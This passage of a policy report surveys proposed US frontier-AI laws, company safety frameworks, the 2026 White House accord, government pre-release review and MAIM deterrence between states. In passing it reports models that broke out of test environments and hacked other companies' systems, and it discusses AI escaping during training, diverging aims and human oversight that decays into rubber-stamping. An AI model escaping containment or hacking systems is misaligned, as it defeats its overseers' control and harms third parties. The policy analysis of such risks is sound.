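Regulators usually know less about a model than the company that built it, and FRONTIER and MONITOR would address this by using outside specialists. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports FRONTIER, argues that specialist firms have more expertise and capacity than the Commerce Department. The department would decide who qualifies for a licence and would step in only when a catastrophe was imminent. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, adds that competing verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for Congress to amend a law, and that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable in practice.

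Revoking a verifier's licence works well when failures are small and frequent, because the regulator soon learns which ones are careless. For catastrophes, however, the first clear evidence of a poor audit might be the disaster itself. Verifiers that compete for developers' business may also have a reason to be lenient. SAFE avoids that conflict by using government evaluators, but the government would have to recruit people who could earn far more at the companies they inspect.

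Both designs also need tests that work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed OpenAI's proposed federal framework and found that its most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, relied on methods "that do not yet exist". Two years earlier, Bengio and colleagues had argued more narrowly that tests can sometimes show that a model is dangerous but cannot reliably show that it is not. A model that fails to build a weapon in one test might succeed with better tools or slightly different instructions.

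#### Who has to prove what

Tests can miss dangers, so the rules for handling inconclusive evidence matter. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer subject to an emergency order could ask for a rapid hearing, where the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order. If the evidence was inconclusive, the developer would have a good chance of getting the order lifted. Under a licensing system like MONITOR's, a model stays off the market until the regulator approves it, which may not happen if the evidence is inconclusive.

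Bengio and colleagues want to put the burden of proof on developers. Companies would make safety cases, and governments would set the acceptable level of risk, check the cases with independent experts and hold developers liable if their claims prove false. This partly answers the objection that regulators know less than the companies they regulate, because the company has to explain its own system. However, regulators still need enough expertise to recognise a bad argument, and a company can leave out evidence that regulators do not know about. Bengio and colleagues would therefore also give outside auditors deep access to a model from the start of its development.

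A check at release can also come too late. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs points to models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. A law that applied only to release would not have prevented such incidents. SAFE's tests come earlier, before internal deployment, but a model could still do harm during training.

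#### Limiting the pace

SAFE is the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Under the bill, CAISI, the government's testing centre, could require companies to set and keep to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing a model. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

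Both kinds of limit are hard to apply. A limit on capabilities addresses the danger directly, but a company could break it by accident because researchers may not know how capable a model will be until they have trained it. Bengio and colleagues note that developers often discover new abilities only after release. A limit on inputs such as compute is easier to follow because a company knows in advance how much it plans to use. But this limit becomes looser as training methods improve, and Bengio and colleagues estimated that they were becoming about 2.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, a company could use the same amount of compute two years later to do what once took about six times as much. CAISI would have to keep lowering the limit to hold progress steady.

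A minimum level of human oversight avoids some of these problems, because an inspector can check whether people approve experiments and have the time to understand them. But people may approve whatever the AI proposes, so the draft would need a definition of "meaningful" that rules this out.

#### Liability

Liability lets the developer judge what is safe and makes it pay for the harm it causes, whereas licensing and pacing rules require a regulator to decide in advance what is safe. Bengio and colleagues would hold developers responsible for harms they could reasonably foresee and prevent, including harms from releasing a powerful system whose behaviour they cannot predict. SAFE would make developers liable for some unintended actions their models take against third parties.

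Liability works best when the company can afford the damages and a court still exists to hear the case. It does little about the largest harms. A $500 billion company cannot pay for a $10 trillion disaster, and if a catastrophe killed most people, nobody could sue. Compulsory insurance would help with middle-sized disasters, because insurers would charge careless developers more, but no insurer could cover the largest.

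#### Waiting for the rules to start

Hashim and colleagues regard timing as SAFE's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Under the race formula, with the invented rates used earlier (0.2 a year for dangerous AI and 0.1 for adequate safety), a rule that halves dangerous work lowers the risk from 67% to 50% if it starts at once, and to 56% if it starts after 18 months. If the rate for dangerous AI is instead 0.9 a year, which matches the fastest end of the AI Futures Project's forecast, the immediate rule lowers the risk from 90% to 82%, but the delayed rule lowers it only to 88%, losing more than three-quarters of the benefit.

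The emergency orders fill part of the gap, but to use them well, the Commerce Secretary has to know that a model is dangerous, and the evaluators who could find out might not be in place yet. Bengio and colleagues suggested strict requirements that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capability milestones. A legislator who expects slow progress could accept such a law because it would require little until AI reached a milestone. But somebody must already be testing for the milestones, so the evaluators would have to be in place first.

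#### Keeping small projects out

Critics of regulation worry that it will burden harmless research, and most supporters agree that it should not. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to scrutinize the few most powerful systems most closely and to impose as little bureaucracy as possible on small, predictable models and low-risk academic work. The EU's AI Act exempts models that developers build solely for scientific research.

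The July FRONTIER Act would place more duties on larger developers. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, another essay about the bill, anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Only a developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a safety framework and an annual audit. A university laboratory would be very unlikely to reach even the first threshold.

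Thresholds like these are clear, but they become outdated. If training methods keep becoming 2.5 times more efficient each year, then in about two and a half years a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with 10²⁵ operations and face none of the requirements. A July bill from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) would avoid this by defining a frontier model by what it can do. It covers models that perform well at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety, as well as models that someone could modify to do so. But a small laboratory might need expensive tests to find out whether the law applied to it. A law could combine the two approaches by setting a compute threshold that a regulator lowers over time and letting the regulator add any smaller model that proves dangerous.

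### The case for a full halt

A moratorium goes further than any of these bills. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, make the best-known case for one in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow an AI system's aims through training rather than writing them, and that nobody understands this process well enough to control it. The aims may match what the developers wanted while the system is weak but diverge once it is powerful. In their view, a superintelligence with such aims would take the resources people need to live, and people could not stop it. Engineers normally learn from failures, but they could not do so here because the first serious failure would kill everyone.

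Yudkowsky and Soares argue that testing and licensing cannot make superintelligence safe, because tests on a model weak enough to test safely do not show how a much stronger one will behave. They therefore want an international ban. Governments would place large groups of AI chips, perhaps as few as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, under international monitoring and outlaw research into more efficient training methods. As a last resort, governments would be prepared to destroy a data centre that broke the ban.

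In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a different kind of halt, a national moratorium on building new data centres for AI. He wanted to give democracy time to catch up and to make sure the technology benefits working people and not only the richest. His case does not depend on AI being likely to kill everyone. A moratorium on construction would be easier to enforce because large building sites are hard to hide. But it would leave existing data centres running, and researchers could keep making AI more capable with the compute they already had.

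Other supporters of regulation stop short of a general halt for several reasons. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2024 that advanced AI could help to cure diseases and raise living standards, but a ban would delay those benefits. They also wanted measures that people could support even if they disagreed about how fast AI would progress, whereas a ban appeals mainly to people who already expect disaster soon. Beyer hopes that SAFE will lead to "an age of responsible AI innovation". A halt in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to carry on, and a worldwide halt would require rival states to inspect each other's data centres.

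The sharpest disagreement is over whether anyone can show that a system is safe before it becomes too powerful to stop. Those who think this is possible have reason to prefer licensing, which lets safe systems through. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can do it with present knowledge. The two positions may be closer in practice than they look. If a licensing law required convincing proof that a superintelligence would be safe, and no developer could supply it, the law would in effect ban superintelligence within its jurisdiction, while still allowing weaker systems whose developers could meet the standard.

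## The view that developers should govern themselves under outside scrutiny

The Trump administration and most large American AI companies would rather let each developer write its own safety rules while selected outsiders check how well it follows them. Not all of the companies oppose legislation, and Anthropic and OpenAI have drafted proposals for federal rules. But the companies regard self-governance as the system that can work now, whatever Congress does later.

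### Knowledge, speed and the race with China

A developer knows its own models better than any inspector could. It can also act immediately on what it learns, as OpenAI did when it paused staff access to a model built for long tasks.

Companies can also change their rules faster than legislatures can. In California, a weaker law took effect more than 15 months after the veto of SB 1047, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. The White House accord took about a week. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began thinking about what became the accord at a state dinner the week before the signing. Critics can cite the same report as evidence that a company helped write the rules it would have to follow.

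The administration's main concern is keeping the country's lead in AI. In May 2026 President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on AI because he disliked the text. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", he told reporters, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, and he did not want to get in the way of that. In the version he signed in June, the administration takes credit for refusing to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president made a similar case for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. If American law slowed only American companies, the lead might pass to developers beyond its reach.

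The argument from knowledge is better at showing who should run the tests than who should decide what happens when a model fails one. In the earlier example, two competing companies both knew that testing was worth doing, and both skipped it. Supporters of self-governance therefore need something that makes a company keep its promises when doing so becomes expensive.

### How a safety framework works

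The basic promise is the safety framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) is a typical example. It starts by naming the dangers the company tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. OpenAI chose dangers it considered plausible, measurable and severe, and defined severe as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

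Staff then test each new model for these dangers. Automated tests are easy enough to repeat during development, and specialists can follow them with slower, more thorough tests.

The company compares the results with two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model reaches "High" if it removes a bottleneck on how many attacks people can carry out, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches "Critical", as Astra did, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help.

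A model rated High needs safeguards before release, which might include monitoring users and protecting the model against theft. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, since it could do great harm if somebody stole it or it escaped before training ended.

Finally, a group of OpenAI staff reviews the evidence on whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders then decide, and a committee of the board can overrule them.

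The last step depends most on judgement. The framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, but it sets no figure for the risk that may remain. Everyone in the chain works for the company or sits on its board. OpenAI has since added checks at earlier stages. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, a model now needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

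### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 applies a similar idea to the six companies that signed it. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control, each meant to catch failures in the one before.

The accord included no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some. Stan (2026) sets them out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

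| Layer | What the company should do | First deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that it does not hack other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checking team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
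| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and make sure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The first layer is broader than much of the law. It applies during training, while a licence like the MONITOR Act's would apply only at release. It also covers alignment as well as cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

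The deadlines are less demanding than they look. A company could meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, because, as Stan points out, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Each company also sets its own minimum standards. The wording on board committees is even weaker. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim" to have such a committee meet.

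A company that ignores the accord faces no stated consequences, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). The administration has applied some informal pressure instead. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs its task force, the Super Intelligence Force. In October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). It has until about mid-February 2027 to work out how the government should handle rapid AI development. Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that the task force has commissioned a study of three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models and accountability for them.

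### Government review before release

The administration also reviews some models before the public gets them. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, leads the group, according to *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a guide by the law firm Ropes & Gray. The NSA's director consults three other senior officials, then decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".

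A participating developer discusses a model with the government during its development. If the NSA's director decides the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, before anyone else gets it. The partners can use the time to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

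Before the order, some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves new medicines. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, the final text rules out any mandatory licence or preclearance.

The government restricted releases before the review system was ready. In June it imposed export controls that stopped Anthropic from releasing its Mythos 5 and Fable models, according to the business news site PYMNTS. Later that month OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to partners vetted by the government. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk consultancy RANE, reports that OpenAI did this under pressure and objected to such a process becoming the long-term default. RANE thought these kinds of restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors, which is the harm the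 light-touch approach was supposed to avoid.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the review is voluntary "in name only". This seems a fair description of June, but later developments are harder to judge. The White House had still not published the review framework by mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026), although a coalition of campaign groups had asked for its release (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It is also unclear which companies take part. The NSA's deputy director did not name them when discussing the programme in August (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026).

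Some secrecy is easy to defend, because a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to score below the threshold. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, assess the models first. It also calls for public criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

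The review has two larger gaps as a defence against catastrophe. Its test measures skill at cyberattacks, so a model that has dangerous aims or is good at designing pathogens could pass. The review also leaves out open-weight models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), even though nobody can recall these models after release.

CAISI's voluntary testing is a separate programme that takes place in classified settings, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

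### Evaluators inside the companies

External evaluators can tell the public things that reviewers in a classified process cannot. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares these staff to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

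OpenAI's four embedded assessors, including METR, each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The comparison with bank examiners is useful mainly for describing access. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can punish the bank, whereas METR can only publish what it finds and hope that somebody acts on it. Its right to publish is therefore unusually important. If a report is delayed by a few months, the company could replace the model before the report appears.

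Redactions do less damage if the evaluator can still explain how the hidden evidence affected its judgement. In its October review of Anthropic's risk report, METR disclosed that some withheld examples, which readers could not check, had lowered its opinion of the company's monitoring.

### Pressure from staff

Employees see more than any evaluator, and they are hard to replace. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risk surged afterwards, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left soon after and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

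In October Yoshua Bengio urged others to leave too, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). If many people left, the companies would find it harder to recruit and would lose the reassurance that careful people are in charge, but fewer people would remain inside to object to a risky training run. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has spoken out without leaving. He put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk.

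Employees who speak out can lose money. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. California's SB 53 now bars frontier developers from punishing staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager, and requires the larger companies to provide an anonymous internal channel. But the protection from punishment covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It might not cover an engineer on another team who noticed something alarming, or a safety researcher who went to a newspaper.

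### Joint restraint and antitrust law

Competing companies could escape the race if they all agreed to slow down. But American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. A company may pause on its own, but promising to pause if its rivals do the same could be illegal.

A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, holding that the law does not let an industry decide for itself that competition is unsafe. AI companies have more freedom to agree on technical standards, as the accord's signatories plan to do at regular meetings, but a standard that worked by delaying everyone's next model would be legally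 riskier. The companies are also largely free to lobby together for a law that slows them all down.

Subscribers to AI chatbots brought an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers treat the company leaders' public support for slower development as an unlawful agreement. They will probably need evidence of an actual agreement, since executives can hold the same opinion without one. Even a weak case could make company lawyers wary of safety talks, because an antitrust plaintiff who wins can recover three times the damage.

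Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering such talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for companies that want to share test results or report incidents to one another, but it would reassure companies much less if they wanted to agree on a joint pause.

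### Promises that a company can rewrite

The main objection to self-governance is that companies can rewrite their own promises. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the pact lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, for example, tracked the danger that AI could become too persuasive, but the 2025 version dropped it from the list. The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to remain more careful than the rival, but a company is most likely to use the exception when competition is fiercest.

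Defenders reply that publicity and auditors make it expensive to break promises. In the example of the two companies, each earned an extra $2 billion by skipping tests. Suppose an auditor has an even chance of exposing a company that does this. Skipping tests would then lose money on average if exposure cost the company more than $4 billion in lost customers, staff and investment. If the chance of exposure were only one in ten, the cost would have to exceed $20 billion. Better access for auditors raises the chance of exposure, and wider publicity raises its cost.

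Rewriting a promise openly may harm a company less than breaking it in secret, because there is no deception to expose. California has made such rewriting somewhat harder with SB 53, which requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The company can still weaken its promise, but it has to explain why where its staff, customers and evaluators can see. The accord has no equivalent rule for the internal standards that the six companies are due to adopt by 31 January, so a company that never published its standards could later weaken them without outsiders noticing.

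## The view that states should threaten to disable dangerous projects

A country's laws and its companies' promises do little to restrain a project in a rival country, but some strategists think a threat could. A state that expects a rival's superintelligence to dominate it or escape control has a strong reason to disable the project first, and a rival that knows this may decide not to build it. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) set out this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

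### Why a state might make the threat

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes two fears. The first is that one state could dominate the others. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might even find a way to neutralise their nuclear forces. Promises would not reassure the rivals, since Russia, for example, would not trust the United States to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. The second fear is that the developer could lose control of its AI, which would endanger its allies as much as its enemies.

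Both fears are greatest during what Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion, when AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A country a few months behind can normally hope to catch up, but the gap might become decisive if a recursion compressed a decade of research into those months.

MAIM is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation. In the TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt predicted that it would become "the default regime" as governments recognised the danger. They also wanted the United States to openly state its position on rival projects.

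### The conditions for a credible threat

For the threat to work, four things must be true:

- the threatening state can see how far the rival has progressed;
- it has the means to disable the project;
- the rival knows what would provoke an attack;
- the threatening state can bear the retaliation.

Some invented numbers show how these conditions interact. Suppose that a state sees a 20% chance that a rival's project will soon give the rival dominance, and that an attack has a 50% chance of stopping the project. The attack then has a 10% chance of preventing the rival's dominance, so it makes sense only if that dominance would be more than ten times as bad as the likely retaliation. If better intelligence raised the state's estimate from 20% to 80%, the threshold would fall from ten times to 2.5 times.

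The rival makes a calculation of its own. Let G be what it would gain from superintelligence, C the extra harm it would suffer from an attack compared with giving up voluntarily, and q the chance that an attack stops it. It gives up only if

q > G/(G + C)

If G is ten times C, the threat deters the rival only if q is above 91%. If an attack would leave the rival no worse off than giving up, the rival has reason to go ahead unless failure is certain.

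Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND raised this problem in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, pointing out that a state loses its programme whether it halts it or is attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still be useful if it applies only to especially risky methods, such as a recursion. A state that avoided those methods could keep the benefits of its other AI work. In the formula, G would then be only the extra gain from the risky method. If G were twice C, a 67% chance of failure would be enough to deter the state.

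### Deterrence and covert sabotage

Deterrence succeeds when nobody attacks, whereas covert sabotage has an effect only if somebody carries it out. Barrett and Baum had sabotage in mind when they cited Stuxnet. In the race formula, sabotage adds a delay, while deterrence slows the arrival of dangerous AI for as long as the threat is credible.

Sabotage and deterrence also need different amounts of secrecy. A saboteur wants the target to suspect nothing, but a threat can deter only those who know about it. If a state proves that it can disable a project by showing how, the rival can repair the weakness. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not require the target to identify its attacker, because the risk of sabotage discourages a developer no matter who is responsible. This seems right for a developer that already expects sabotage. But a developer that mistakes sabotage for an ordinary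 fault will not be discouraged, and one that cannot identify its attacker does not know whom to negotiate with.

Secret attacks can also make a war more likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems. Both sides could then go to war believing they had a good chance of winning.

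### The escalation ladder

Supporters of MAIM propose an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe responses that both sides understand in advance. States would start with spying, then move to covert interference, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. The milder steps are meant to warn a rival that it is approaching a limit while there is still time to negotiate.

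To make this less dangerous, Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states discuss which projects they consider threatening and revise where they draw the line as the technology changes. States would also let each other verify where advanced chips are and inspect data centres, perhaps with the help of AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* adds that developers could build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would endanger fewer civilians.

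These measures could eventually support a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect violations and stop them. The threat of sabotage would give both sides a reason to accept inspections, which would then reduce the need for the threat. They hope MAIM can last for some years, until states have built something more stable.

The most awkward recommendation is that states should avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. Developers need strong security to keep criminals and spies from stealing a dangerous model, but much of that security would also keep out saboteurs. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a case in which projects become so resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage that states can threaten them only with missiles, with no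 milder options left.

### Can a state see what its rival is doing?

States can count data centres more easily than they can judge what happens inside them. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold identifies four difficulties:

- Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much as more hardware. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that it had developed for much less than its American rivals spent.
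- A breakthrough might happen too quickly for spies to report it and leaders to respond.
- The work takes place in many laboratories, some of them spread over several sites.
- The spying could itself raise tension, since an agent who can monitor a project may also be able to steal from it.

A false alarm or a missed breakthrough could be disastrous. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence. The United States attacks, and China retaliates. In the opposite case, analysts miss a real breakthrough and the rival becomes dominant. If each side also expects the other to attack on weak evidence, each has a reason to strike first.

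Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race rather than MAIM. Frightened states would spy on each other and consider attacks even without MAIM, which would at least encourage them to exchange information. They add that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to act.

Their reply is convincing about where the fear comes from but less so about false alarms, because a government that has publicly promised to attack may find it harder to wait for better evidence. Inspections would help, but states would have to agree to them before a crisis began.

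### Where is the line?

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem". Each advance looks too small to justify an attack, so a rival might reach superintelligence without clearly crossing a line.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a usable threshold. They think a huge group of AIs designing the next generation without people would clearly justify disruption. They also think deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no enemy has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja do accept that a threshold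 as vague as "AGI" would not influence anyone.

In the power grid example, everyone would notice if the grid failed, so the uncertainty is about how the United States would respond. With a recursion, a rival might also not know whether the line had been crossed. Rendall and colleagues note that AI agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering. A laboratory where people approve every experiment may look much the same from outside as one where they have stopped checking. To use a recursion as a line, states would probably need inspectors who could examine how the research was done.

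### How quickly would a project recover?

A sabotaged project may soon resume. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere, and that new methods may let it spread the work over many sites. An attack on buildings also leaves the researchers' knowledge and any copies of the model stored elsewhere intact.

The RAND critics doubt that either superpower could do enough damage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats their argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

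Hendrycks and Khoja answer this only indirectly, by stressing that the hardware is hard to replace or protect. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself against these threats, but doing so would slow its research, which is part of what the threatening state wants.

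Much therefore depends on whether an attack delays the target by a few months or a few years. With the invented rates used earlier, stopping all dangerous work for three months would lower the risk only from 67% to 65%, and few governments would risk a war for so small a reduction. Quick recovery also weakens deterrence, because a rival that expects to lose only three months has little reason to give up.

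### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and argue that MAIM lacks them or may lack them. The main differences are these:

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | A nuclear attack | Progress that a rival considers threatening |
| Warning | Incoming missiles are easy to detect | Spies have to judge secret research |
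| Timing | The victim retaliates after an attack | The rival attacks before superintelligence exists |
| Effect of the response | Almost certain devastation | The project may stop, slow down or survive |
| Risk of losing control | Weapons do not launch themselves | An AI system might act against its owner |

Hendrycks and Khoja say such comparisons apply the wrong standard. Under MAD, states threaten to retaliate, whereas under MAIM they threaten to act early, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM therefore does not require weapons that can survive a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAD has lasted even though its supposed conditions have never fully held.

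Mazarr objects to MAIM's reliance on acting early. He argues that MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by attacking first, whereas MAIM makes attacking first the official policy. He and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also noted that a state might be able to block an attack if it reached superintelligence before its rival struck, which gives it a reason to hurry.

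A state could deter sabotage of its AI projects by making a bigger threat. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. The United States could also promise massive retaliation, protect its data centres and hide its progress. Wildeford and Delaney consider this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines and an agreed escalation ladder.

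### Formal models and rival strategies

Game theorists have begun to examine these incentives. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts with a nuclear first strike. Let π be the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of the strike. Striking first makes sense only if victory is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

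Suppose that I is 10, D is 1,000 and π is 10%. A first strike would then be worthwhile only if victory were worth more than 9,100. If D doubles, that threshold rises to 18,100, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive.

The same paper argues that a race to AGI lacks this restraint. The losing state cannot retaliate, because the winner dominates it in every domain. If the winner's AI escapes control, the loser suffers the full disaster too, even if it held back. This is a good reason to look for a deterrent that works before the race ends, but it is not evidence that threats of sabotage would be credible enough to provide one.

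*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives more reason to hope for restraint without threats. It models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Their choices depend on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence and how uncertain the technology is. Self-interest alone could lead them to a moratorium. The states can only race or pause, so the model does not test MAIM directly. But it suggests that persuading governments of the danger could achieve some of what MAIM seeks through threats.

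Other strategists would rather reduce the temptation to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a leading state could convince others that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also keep up with the other's progress and make its own infrastructure harder to disable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want a more resilient AI industry, partly so that American progress can continue without disruption.

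These strategies conflict with MAIM over whether AI projects should stay vulnerable. If superintelligence arrives gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects, no single advance would let one state dominate, and resilience looks safer. But if a recursion could produce a decisive lead within months, resilience looks dangerous because nobody could stop the project. Resilience also does less than MAIM to address misalignment, since a well-protected developer can still lose control of its system.

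### What governments have said

Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have publicly accepted or rejected MAIM. In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney saw this lack of shared understanding as a weakness, because a rival may dismiss a threat as a bluff if nobody has stated it officially.

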